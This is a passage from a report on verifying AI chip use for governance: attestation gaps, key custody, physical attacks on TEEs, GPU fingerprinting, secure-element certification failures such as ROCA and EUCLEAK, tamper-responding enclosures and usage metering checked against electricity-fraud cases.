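Both reports can be accurate and still omit something important. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers gaps in measurement perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to restrict the development of dangerous AI. The post's main example is an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits. The auditors stressed that some settings affect how a program behaves but may not be included in its measurement, so the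 program's behaviour can change while its measurement stays the same.

The setting that matters to a regulator may be which model a program loads. If the measurement covers an approved program but not the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), attestation can't distinguish a permitted model from a prohibited one, however strong its cryptography, because both produce the same evidence.

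Designers can close such gaps one at a time. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes a configuration file in the launch measurement. The first program to run then enforces the settings in that file, fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcome to the signed report. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how NVIDIA has extended attestation to network cards and the switches that connect GPUs, which lets a verifier examine more of a cluster than its processors.

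But an outsider can't easily tell how complete the measurements are. Gu and colleagues could count the 64 records, but most of the relevant firmware is closed. They also couldn't determine the purpose of some controls that remain visible to the host in confidential mode, and asked NVIDIA to explain them. For now, a verifier has to ask NVIDIA, which chose the records, what they leave out.

### Changes after start-up

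The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may take measurements when it starts, store them, and sign them much later when a request arrives. A verifier that requests a report every hour may therefore receive 24 new signatures a day on the same startup measurements.

How much this matters depends on whether the measured component can change while the machine runs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware prevents anyone from modifying GPU firmware between loading and the next reset. If that protection works, a measurement of the firmware stays accurate until the next reset. A confidential virtual machine is more exposed, because someone who exploits a flaw in its operating system could alter programs after the launch measurement. Companies that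 build private AI services try to limit this risk by stripping the operating system down to the few parts they need.

An unchanged chip can also become less trustworthy when somebody discovers a flaw in its firmware. The verifier compares the chip with the manifest for the version it reports, so a chip with outdated firmware can still match. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page reported a CPU flaw that let someone in control of a server's low-level software fake AMD's signed report, and AMD listed corrected firmware dated August. Once a flaw is known, a verifier should reject reports from the older version even if every signature is valid. This requires a minimum-version rule and someone responsible for updating it.

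### Who made the key, and who kept a copy

A signature shows which key signed a report, but the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer for the key's history. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two ways of putting a key into a device. In the first, the factory generates the key outside the device and copies it in, so it must protect the machine that made the key and the route to the chip. Encrypting the key on the way doesn't fully solve the problem, because the factory must then protect the encryption key too. In the second, the device generates its own key and never releases the secret part. The factory then only has to ensure that it certifies the right public key, the non-secret number others use to check the device's signatures.

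Under either method, a few companies decide which keys count as real. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Revocation offers limited protection against a custodian who certifies a false key, because NVIDIA can revoke only certificates it knows are bad. The revocation service would report an undiscovered false certificate as good.

A verifier can reduce this exposure by storing the public keys of particular devices and accepting only those, instead of accepting every device that a manufacturer vouches for. Birkholz and colleagues also describe this arrangement. An export agency could keep a list of every chip's identity key, recorded at the time of sale. If a key custodian later certified a key for a chip that didn't exist, that key would not be on the list. The list would not help if the custodian had kept a copy of a real chip's key, so the agency would still want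 to know where NVIDIA generates the keys and whether any copies survive.

### Work outside the attested environment

A server can run several virtual machines at once, and their reports are separate. A valid report from one contains no information about what another is doing. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole" in the plan, and gives a rough calculation of its size. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and suppose that 1 percent of its capacity goes to undeclared work:

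- whole data centre: 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second
- undeclared work: 1 percent of 10^19 = 10^17 operations a second
- time to reach 10^24 operations: 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The post rounds this to "about 100 days". It uses 10^24 operations because MIRI's draft treaty sets its "strict threshold" there. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take ten times as long, a little over three years.

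One percent of this data centre's capacity equals 100 chips working full time, or every chip working about 14 minutes a day. To keep undeclared work below 10^24 operations over a year, a verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3 percent of the site's capacity. For a site with 100,000 chips, the margin would be 0.03 percent.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. They assume that the chips run at full speed, which they rarely do in training. At 40 percent of that speed, the 116 days become about 290. Short stretches of time on many machines are also harder to use for training than 100 chips side by side. But even if the figures were off by a factor of ten, collecting reports only from the machines that the operator chooses to declare would still leave a gap. To close it, a verifier must account for all the site's computation, using measurements from outside the chips as well.

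### What the vendors do not promise

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestation reports, including those used to verify NVIDIA GPUs. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both considered such attacks outside the scope of their products. AMD wrote in a security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Intel wrote in an announcement the same day, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope.

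This position is reasonable for cloud customers. A hospital that rents GPUs mostly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators, who would all attack through software. The cloud company already uses locked cages and cameras to stop people from opening its servers, and it would lose customers if they caught it tampering with the servers itself. Stronger memory protection can also make memory less reliable. One optional mode on some Intel processors stores a check value beside each line of memory, in space that would otherwise help to correct memory errors.

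In chip governance, the suspect is the operator, who owns the cages and cameras, so these do not restrain the suspect and may well keep the inspector out. Birkholz and colleagues anticipated this problem in general terms, writing that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises, "whereas devices owned by others would not be" trusted, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. Gloria Z expects that a state that is party to a treaty would find it comparatively easy to physically extract keys.

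The vendors' replies are therefore decisive where the operator is the suspect and can work on its servers undisturbed. A verifier can't cite the manufacturer's security claims to support a report when those claims expressly exclude that situation. It would need other evidence that nobody had interfered with the server, such as an intact seal that its own inspectors had applied, or a key in a chip certified to resist tampering by whoever holds it. The replies don't show that every operator has forged reports or could do so cheaply.

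Neither company changed its position in 2026, though Intel has become more explicit. Intel (2026), a technical paper first issued in November 2025 and revised in April, rates the company's memory protections against physical attacks in a table. Protection of confidentiality is rated "Partial". Protection against unauthorised changes is "No" in one mode and "Partial" in another, and protection against replay of old data is "No" in both. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on information leaks from Intel's confidential machines, again referred readers to AMD's published threat model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to resist.

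AMD treats flaws within that scope very differently. In a February bulletin, it announced firmware fixes for several, some of which its own audits had found (AMD, 2026). NVIDIA's GPU protection has similar limits. According to Gu and colleagues, it excludes sophisticated physical attacks and loss of service, so NVIDIA doesn't promise that a chip will answer an attestation request if the operator wants to prevent it.

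### The case for using it anyway

Few of those who might want to deceive a verifier are states with undisturbed access to a server. Attestation is a strong obstacle to anyone who has to work remotely. It also makes deception harder for a commercial operator with physical access. Today, such an operator can enter a false figure in a form. With attestation, it would have to forge reports for thousands of servers in secret, which would take a good deal of equipment and involve technicians and contractors, any of whom could talk.

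Attestation also lets an auditor check what software a company is running without reading its customers' data. Gloria Z points out that a treaty auditor could do this in much the same way as a phone app that checks a private AI service before sending it a message. If the approved software keeps a log or blocks certain uses, the auditor can confirm that this software started and leave the conversations encrypted. The auditor would still have to review the software, because a measurement only identifies which program started.

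Companies are paying to improve this technology for commercial reasons. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have all designed AI services around protected computing because customers want assurance that the provider can't read their data. Progress has been quick, probably faster than a regulator starting from nothing could have managed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how systems with several GPUs can now encrypt the links between them, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for an entire rack of its Vera Rubin chips at close to normal speed.

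Commercial demand will probably keep improving coverage, speed and software auditing, but it gives vendors much less reason to defend a chip against its owner. Gloria Z, who is optimistic about the technology overall, concedes that a company gains little by making a private AI service robust against extreme adversaries. Governments that want that protection will likely have to require it or pay for it.

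### Remedies under study

One proposal is to publish the design of the root of trust, the small security circuit that holds a device's keys and checks its firmware. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs of this kind, and manufacturers have put some open designs into commercial products such as Chromebooks. Experts from rival countries could examine the same design for errors or hidden functions, and it would help them judge whether the measurements are complete. Examiners would still have to cut up sample chips to check that the foundry followed the design.

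Another option is to divide control of the keys. Gloria Z suggests using more keys to spread trust across several parties. For example, a chip might carry two identity keys, one certified by its manufacturer and the other by an international body, and a report would count only if both signatures were valid. A corrupt custodian at either organisation could then not fake a chip's identity alone. However, both keys would sit in the same piece of silicon, so this protects much less against someone who can extract secrets from the chip.

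*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to identify a GPU without a stored key. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and small differences affect the timing of their internal operations. Tee and Happel would record these differences before sale and check them afterwards. Their program makes different parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms the fingerprint. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that changes the race each time, so an old answer does not fit a new request.

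Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. When they used the better match of the two runs, they identified the right GPU 100 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent.

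This result is promising for a first test, but a frontier developer has far more than 24 chips, and near-matches become more common as the register grows. Tee and Happel also acknowledge that they have not established whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes or years of use. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, offer a little evidence on stability. Using a different timing method, they found that one GPU's fingerprint barely changed over six hours at full load. They also got a perfect score for telling chips apart, but they compared only two chips, and an easier pair because they were different products. They say their guarantee is "not tamper-proof" against a host with physical control.

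The accuracy figures also come from tests in which nobody tried to disguise the chips. Tee and Happel leave open whether a determined operator could produce the right answer without the GPU. Settling that question would take repeated adversarial testing, preferably with help from people who know the chip's internal design.

Using the fingerprint to check a chip's location also requires precise timing. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a 10-millisecond uncertainty in the round trip corresponds to 1,500 kilometres. To place a chip within that distance, the verifier would need to know the expected computation time to within about a third of one percent.

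Fingerprints would still require a custodian. Whoever registers the chips holds the correct answers to future requests, and would have to guard them as carefully as NVIDIA guards its signing keys. A fingerprint also identifies only the silicon, not the firmware running on it, so a verifier would still need signed measurements to learn what the chip had loaded.

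## Estimate how long a chip can protect its key

Attestation and timed location checks both depend on the attestation key staying inside the chip. Data-centre GPUs have been signing reports for only a few years, too short a time to show how long the key will stay there. Secure elements have a much longer record. These small chips, used in bank cards, passports and login security keys, are built and certified to protect cryptographic keys from whoever holds the chip. Criminals have had decades to attack them and many reasons to do so.

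### How evaluators grade resistance

Secure elements usually go through a Common Criteria evaluation, in which an accredited laboratory tests the product and a national agency reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in such evaluations. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) counted 5,394 certified products in November 2023, most of which had cost hundreds of thousands of euros to evaluate.

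A certificate states an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which mostly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and its development. A verifier will get more use from a separate grade called attack potential, which estimates how much effort it would take to defeat the chip. The rules for smartcards and similar chips are in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators give points for six factors:

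- how long the attack takes
- how expert the attacker must be
- how much unpublished knowledge of the design the attack requires
- how many specimens the attacker needs
- how expensive the equipment is
- whether the attacker needs special test specimens, such as ones with known secrets

Evaluators score each attack in two parts. The first part covers all the work up to a first successful demonstration. The second part covers the work someone with the first attacker's written instructions would need to repeat the attack on another copy of the chip. The sum is the attack's score, and the easiest attack determines the chip's grade.

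The score sheet below uses ENISA's points for two invented chips.

| Factor | Chip A: finding | Chip A: repeating | Chip B: finding | Chip B: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Several experts: 7 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
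| Specimens | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 5 | Standard: 2 |
| Test specimens | Not needed: 0 | Not applicable | Not needed: 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 21 | 5 |

Both chips score 26, so both are rated as resisting attackers with "moderate" potential, the grade for scores of 25 to 30. A score of 15 or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 earns "basic", 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", and 31 or more "high".

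Chips A and B would protect a fleet very differently. Suppose that repeating the attack takes five working days on chip A and two hours on chip B. Attacking a thousand A chips would then take one skilled person about 20 years, while a thousand B chips would take one unskilled person about a year. A verifier should therefore ask for the separate marks for finding and repeating the attack, not just the grade. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, points out that the general Common Criteria method does not separate the two, so these marks may not exist for an AI chip.

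In the worst case for a fleet, finding the attack reveals a master key that every chip shares. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators then give no points for repeating the attack, so Chip A's score would fall from 26 to 16 and its grade from "moderate" to "basic".

### Adjusting the grade for an operator

The smartcard grades assume an attacker who has to obtain the chips and the design documents. A large AI operator already has thousands of chips, and it may have signed a non-disclosure agreement of the kind under which chipmakers share "restricted" knowledge. Against such an operator, chip A should lose its two points for knowledge and its one point for specimens. Its score then drops by a grade, to 23.

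The operator also has much more time to attack a chip than the laboratory does. ENISA gives the example of a lost card whose issuer deactivates its keys within days of learning of the loss. An attack that takes a week isn't practical against that card. But an operator that wants to extract a key from its own chip won't report the chip missing, and it can keep the chip for years. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, and evaluators estimate the duration of longer attacks by extrapolation.

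The scale also stops at "high", so a chip that scores 31 gets the same grade as one that scores 45. This matters little to a bank, which can absorb some fraud. But a verifier who suspects a state with a specialist laboratory would want to know how far above 31 the chip scored, and the certificate doesn't show this.

The four levels of FIPS 140-3 specify which protections a module must have, but don't estimate the effort needed to defeat them. Level 1 requires only production-grade components, so it offers almost no protection against someone who holds the device. Level 4 requires protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures and a protective envelope around the whole module, and few devices reach it. In *Part II* of a study of secure hardware for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) knew of four Level 4 devices, from two manufacturers, as of April 2025.

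### ROCA: a flaw that required no access to the chip

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues announced a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library's widely used function for generating RSA keys produced weak ones. Anyone with a device's public key and enough computing power could work out the matching secret key.

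According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the function's foundations date to 2000 and it was first used about ten years later, "after thorough reviews". Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the function as part of the library. The reviewers and certifiers both missed the weakness, which went undetected for about seven years of use. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in some devices certified to EAL5+ and to FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

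Nobody seems to have published a full count of the certifications it passed. *sec-certs* (2023), an earlier study by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, found more than a hundred certificates that refer to two of the affected chips. Some of the certified products may never have used the faulty function, so this count is only a rough indication.

The warning spread slowly and unevenly. Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, according to Flaherty's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*. Yubico, a maker of security keys, had replaced the function in the devices it shipped after 6 June, according to its *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017). On 20 June an Austrian e-health provider sent a memo about the flaw to all EU members. The memo named two affected products. Estonia's identity card contained a different chip with the same library, and the Estonian government didn't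 realise the memo concerned its card.

Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) found out from the researchers on 30 August. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 800,000 cards were affected, in a country of 1.3 million people who use the card to sign documents and reach some 1,500 state services. The police, who issue the cards, at first saw no reason to suspend them, but as the risk grew, they suspended 760,000 certificates on 3 November.

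Cardholders could update their cards from a home computer or at a police service point. By 8 December they had updated about 330,000 cards, and the authorities planned to revoke the remaining certificates on 1 April 2018. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) acknowledges that the country would have suffered much more if the card's firmware had not contained several cryptographic libraries, which gave engineers an alternative to switch to. RIA estimated that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide. Infineon developed a new function with the researchers and BSI, and issued new firmware for its Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many PCs.

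ROCA affected the keys that devices had generated for themselves, the method that leaves custodians no copy to misuse. It did not affect the basic identity key in Infineon's TPMs, because the factory had generated that key with a slower method. Keeping an AI chip's key away from custodians therefore makes the quality of the chip's own key generation more important, and the verifier should have experts examine it.

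The repair also relied on honest Estonian cardholders, who wanted working cards and could prove their identity to a police officer if necessary. If a similar flaw exposed the attestation keys of an AI fleet, a verifier couldn't trust a replacement key just because the old key had signed it, since someone else might have the old key. The verifier would need a second, unaffected key in each chip, or inspectors who could visit every site.

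### EUCLEAK: a flaw that required possession

In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed that an expert with specialised equipment and physical possession of a device could recover secret keys that another part of Infineon's library was supposed to protect. The flaw, which NinjaLab named EUCLEAK, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

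Many organisations want staff to use only genuine security keys of an approved model, so they request an attestation from each device when someone registers it. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) warns that an attacker could use a recovered attestation key to create a fraudulent device that passes this check. Chip governance faces a very similar problem.

Yubico learned of the flaw on 19 April 2024. On 21 May it began shipping devices that used its own library in place of Infineon's, and on 3 September it published the advisory, which rated the flaw as moderate. Devices already sold will always have the flaw because Yubico does not allow firmware updates, which it says can introduce new weaknesses. The company did not start a replacement programme. It advised customers to keep hold of their devices and promptly deregister any they lost.

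This is sensible advice for ordinary customers but useless to a verifier who suspects the holder. The same flaw in an AI chip's attestation key would deserve a much higher severity rating than "moderate".

The flaw affected more than Yubico's products. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) gave a similar warning about another brand of security key. BSI told the German news site heise online for its *EUCLEAK* report that it had issued new certificates for three Infineon TPM products with corrected software. It said that some other products could be updated, but users of the rest might have to manage the risk. Germany's national identity card was not vulnerable.

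### One chip or the whole product line

An operator's cost of extracting keys has two parts. Call the one-off cost of finding a method F and the cost of repeating it on each chip R. For n chips:

- total cost = F + n × R
- cost per chip = F ÷ n + R

Suppose F is $5 million and R is $20,000. Extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would cost $205 million, or $20,500 a chip. If R is $50, the total falls to $5.5 million, or $550 a chip. The one-off cost, F, hardly matters when spread over a large fleet, so whether cheating pays depends on R.

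A high R protects a verifier only if the operator needs many keys. At $20,000 each, the keys of 100 chips would cost $7 million in total, and 100 chips can do a lot of undeclared work. The verifier therefore has to compare that cost with what that many chips could do, not with the cost of opening the whole fleet.

ROCA and EUCLEAK were both flaws in a product line, because in each case a mistake in one library weakened every chip that used the affected function. They differed in R, because someone using EUCLEAK still had to get hold of each device and work on it, while someone using ROCA needed only computing time and the public key, which is meant to be shared.

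Flaws of this kind also make it misleading to treat chip failures as independent. Suppose each chip in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of losing its key. If the losses are independent, the verifier should expect about 100 bad chips, and very rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If the only danger is a shared flaw with a 1 percent chance of existing and being used against the whole fleet, the average is still 100, but either none of the chips will be bad or all of them will, so allowing for a few bad chips won't help.

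Certified products often share components. Janovsky and colleagues traced the references between certificates and found that about a dozen chips underlie more than a tenth of all certified products. In November 2023, the ten most widely used chips affected 23 percent of smartcards with valid certificates. The chip at the top of their list had a ROCA-vulnerable library, and 77 other products referred to it directly or indirectly. AI chips are even more concentrated, because a data centre may contain tens of thousands of processors of one model running the same firmware. A uniform fleet is easy to manage, but one newly discovered vulnerability could affect all of it.

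### Enclosures that erase the key

Unlike an AI accelerator, a secure element is small, cool and simple. Putting the attestation key in a certified secure element beside the GPU would protect the key, but the verifier would still need to know that nobody had altered the connection between them. A tamper-responding enclosure around both addresses this problem.

The most detailed proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", a second chip that checks claims about how the operator uses the first. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the attestation key, and could also disable the AI chip permanently. The design keeps this response separate from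 the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Petrie and Aarne's companion report describes the sensors. A fine conductive mesh in the walls changes its electrical properties if someone breaks it. Other sensors monitor radiation, light, voltage, temperature, and the rate of temperature change. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off, such as when chips are in transit or storage. The chip could also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the verifier would notice if the signal stopped.

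Another design, which needs no battery, derives the secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so breaking the enclosure destroys the key. But reading those properties may take seconds, which could be too slow against some intrusions. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this design with active sensors.

How much of this a verifier needs depends on the agreement. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how an operator has used its chips, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. To guarantee future use, the enclosure also has to disable the chip before the operator can remove the controls, because an operator willing to break the agreement openly won't care about leaving marks.

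The proposal's overview says the devices must resist tampering even by states, but also that early versions "may need to compromise on security". The technical report says the public literature suggests that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but that states can probably compromise the best ones available today. It adds that the extra cost of defeating each additional device is difficult to estimate. That cost is R, the most important number for a fleet.

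The public record of the best enclosures doesn't help much in estimating how long a chip can protect its key. Nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices, though researchers did break an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how their protections work, so outsiders can't tell whether the current devices are very strong or whether few skilled people have tried to open them.

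The enclosure must also let heat out. Some AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that carries this heat away has to cross the enclosure's wall. Designers could make cooling easier by enclosing a whole tray or rack of chips. But someone who defeated that enclosure would reach all the chips at once, and a sealed rack is difficult to repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working if a few fail.

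### The cost of accidental erasure

A sensor that reacts to small disturbances will detect more intrusions, but a knock, a cooling failure or a flat battery will also sometimes set it off. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms among their design goals but give no rate, so the rates here are illustrative. If 0.1 percent of chips had a false alarm each year, a fleet of 100,000 separately enclosed chips would have 100 accidental erasures a year, or about two a week. At 1 percent, it would have 1,000 a year, or about 20 a week.

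If the enclosure erases only the key, the chip still works but can no longer prove its identity. Someone the verifier trusts must then examine it and give it a new key, and 20 such visits a week would be a serious burden. If the enclosure destroys the chip, an accident rate of 1 percent a year would destroy about 5 percent of the operator's fleet over five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a total cost increase of 5 percent to satisfy regulations. Accidents alone would use up that allowance, leaving nothing for the enclosures themselves.

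False alarms also make real ones less informative. If 1,000 chips erase their keys by accident in a year and ten do so because someone tried to open them, only about 1 percent of the erasures result from tampering. Operators will ask for less sensitive sensors to save money, and verifiers may be tempted to agree so that they can make fewer visits. Less sensitive sensors are more likely to miss a careful intrusion. A verifier should insist on seeing false-alarm rates from a long trial in a working data centre before agreeing to any sensor settings.

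### Two readings of the record

A defender of certification can point out that secure elements have protected bank cards and passports for decades, even in strangers' hands. Finding EUCLEAK took specialists, and exploiting it requires possession of the device. *sec-certs* adds some statistical support. It matched certified products with a public database of security flaws and found that products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28), though not noticeably fewer.

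But that result excludes smartcards because their makers seldom report flaws to the database. The study could match only two distinct flaws to certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. So few matches could mean that the chips have few flaws or that their makers don't disclose them, and the data don't show which.

A critic will reply that 80 evaluations at the highest level all missed the same mistake. *SoK* lists two more critical flaws, TPM-Fail and Minerva, that researchers found in products with high assurance levels, and it notes that some have asked whether certification is "security theatre". Janovsky and colleagues observed makers respond to a flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw. They also found that 1 percent of cases in the Dutch scheme and 23 percent in the German scheme broke a rule that the components of a layered smartcard product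 must have been evaluated within the last 18 months.

Both are right because they describe different kinds of failure. A laboratory can estimate fairly well what a known attack would cost against a particular chip, and makers who want a good grade have to raise that cost. It can't estimate the cost of exploiting a flaw that nobody has noticed, and repeating the evaluation with similar methods may miss the flaw again. Certification therefore deserves considerable weight as evidence about R, but much less as evidence that no shared flaw exists.

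The two Infineon flaws give a very crude estimate of how often such flaws appear. Both were in use from about 2010 and public by 2024, a rate of one every seven years. At that rate, the chance that at least one would come to light during an AI chip's five-year service life is about 51 percent. With only two events, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance is about 8 to 92 percent. The estimate may be too high because it uses a supplier known for its failures, or too low because it leaves out flaws that someone discovered and kept secret.

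Even the low end is too high for an agreement that would collapse if one library failed. A verifier could require each chip to sign its reports with two keys, held in secure elements that share no designer, library or evaluator. If each element had an independent 51 percent chance of a public flaw over five years, there would be a 26 percent chance that both would have one. Repairing the first flaw promptly would lower the chance that both are exposed at the same time. Because repairs require updates, the verifier should refuse secure elements that cannot receive them, even though Yubico has a respectable reason for selling such elements.

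Certification has continued as before. In February 2026, BSI (2026) certified another Infineon security chip at EAL6 and at the EU's "high" level. A verifier can reasonably use such a chip if it plans for when someone finds the next flaw. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years, but a verifier who relies on one should schedule a new evaluation sooner, preferably by a laboratory that has never tested the product.

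## Check a usage meter against a measurement the operator does not make

A chip whose key is still secret can sign a report of how much computing it has done, but the signature doesn't show that the chip's meter counted correctly. So a verifier also needs a way to check the count. Electricity companies have long had the same problem, because they bill customers using readings from meters in the customers' buildings.

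### What each metering design assumes

The cheapest meter is the H100's existing performance counters, which record arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. Ansari describes a proposal to add logic that would cap these totals at a licensed maximum. The design depends on the operator leaving the firmware alone. Ansari would use this design for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and prefers the enclosed guarantee processor for international agreements.

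Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor an "interlock" if all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the AI chip. An interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's own counters. It could also repeat a sample of the chip's work and compare the answers. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so checking one of them continuously would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

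This design assumes that the enclosure holds and that nobody has compromised the processor inside it. Ansari calls the processor a single point of failure, and adds that the published literature has not addressed how much it would slow the chip to route everything through it. Petrie and Aarne do estimate one part of that cost, the computing power needed to encrypt the traffic on an H100:

| Where the processor sits | Traffic, in gigabytes a second | Cost of encryption, as a share of the chip's computing power |
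|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | About 11 percent |
| On the links to neighbouring chips | 900 | About 3 percent |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 | About 0.5 percent |

A processor on the network connection is cheap and relatively easy to add to existing machines, but it can measure much less of what the chip is doing than one beside the memory.

The third design uses many scattered security blocks with allowances, so a fault in one block matters little. However, Ansari points out that no single boundary protects them all. The design also assumes that whoever issues the allowances issues only the permitted amount.

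A regulator usually wants the total computation for one model, which may have trained on thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors exchange authenticated messages and add up their counts. The processors could then sign a statement that the model used less than a set amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. The total would still depend on counts made inside equipment that the operator holds.

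### Insiders at electricity companies

In 2010 the FBI assessed a smart-meter fraud at a utility in Puerto Rico. Smart meters send their readings to the electricity company automatically. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site that obtained the FBI's bulletin, reports that the losses could reach $400 million a year. The utility's own spot check found that about 10 percent of the meters had been altered. The FBI didn't name the utility, but the site points out that only the publicly owned Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority operates near that scale.

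According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the FBI believed that the people responsible were former employees of the meter's manufacturer and employees of the utility. They altered meters for cash and trained others to do it, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. These prices suggest that repeating the alteration cost little, so many customers could afford it. The bulletin said the fraud was very difficult to detect because the utility read the meters remotely.

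Malta has a fuller record, because its state auditors examined the country's smart meters during a fraud and did not find it. Employees of Enemalta, the national electricity company, were taking bribes to supply customers with altered meters. MaltaToday's *Enemalta employees suspended over 1,000 tampered smart meters* reports that the scheme is thought to have begun in late 2011 and grown rapidly in 2012.

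*ARMS Ltd. Follow-up to the 2011 Auditor General Report* (2012) describes how press reports of meter tampering led Malta's National Audit Office to investigate in April 2012. The auditors sent Enemalta detailed questions, including examples of tampering that they had found online. Enemalta replied that these methods did not work on its meters or would leave traces. The auditors did not verify the answers independently, because that would have required a specialist from abroad, and they thought the cost too high when much of the reported theft might be exaggerated. They were "reasonably assured" that fraud would decline if Enemalta kept up its detection and inspections.

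In June 2014 MaltaToday's *Smart meters’ safety features ‘inexistent’, Grima denies misleading NAO* reported that some of the technical safeguards cited to the auditors did not exist. Enemalta's former chief technical officer denied misleading them. Either way, Enemalta controlled the whole test, because the auditors asked the company about its meters and relied on its answers.

Enemalta announced in February 2014 that it had found about 1,000 altered meters. It had sent suspicious ones to Enel, the Italian company that supplied them. Enel found nothing wrong at first and discovered the alteration only after further tests. A verifier who plans to send a doubtful chip back to its maker should therefore ask which tests the maker will run and whether those tests have ever detected a deliberate alteration.

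The company had suspended nine employees by 20 February, according to The Malta Independent's *Another Enemalta employee suspended in smart meter tampering investigation* (2014). Camilleri (2015), in *Former Enemalta technician jailed for thirty months for installing rigged smart meters*, reports that one technician pleaded guilty to taking bribes, which averaged €1,200 a meter. Former colleagues who had confessed early received two-year sentences. The Malta Independent's *Enemalta smart meter scandal* (2014) reports that the government granted a waiver to the roughly 1,000 customers it had identified as paying the bribes.

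### The energy balance

An electricity company can detect under-reporting without trusting any customer's meter. It measures the electricity entering a street at a point that customers can't reach. It then subtracts the total on the customers' meters and the amount that the cables and transformers should have lost as heat. For example:

- electricity supplied to the street: 1,000 units
- total on the customers' meters: 930 units
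- expected losses: 40 units
- unexplained: 1,000 − 930 − 40 = 30 units

An altered meter reduces the 930 but not the 1,000, so the missing electricity appears in the last line. Electricity taken through an illegal connection appears there too. The company can't identify the customer responsible from the balance, but it can see which street to inspect.

Whether 30 units is suspicious depends on the measurement error. Suppose the upstream reading has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 5 units, the customers' total also has one of 5, and the estimate of losses has one of 10. If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

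- combined standard error = √(5² + 5² + 10²) = about 12 units

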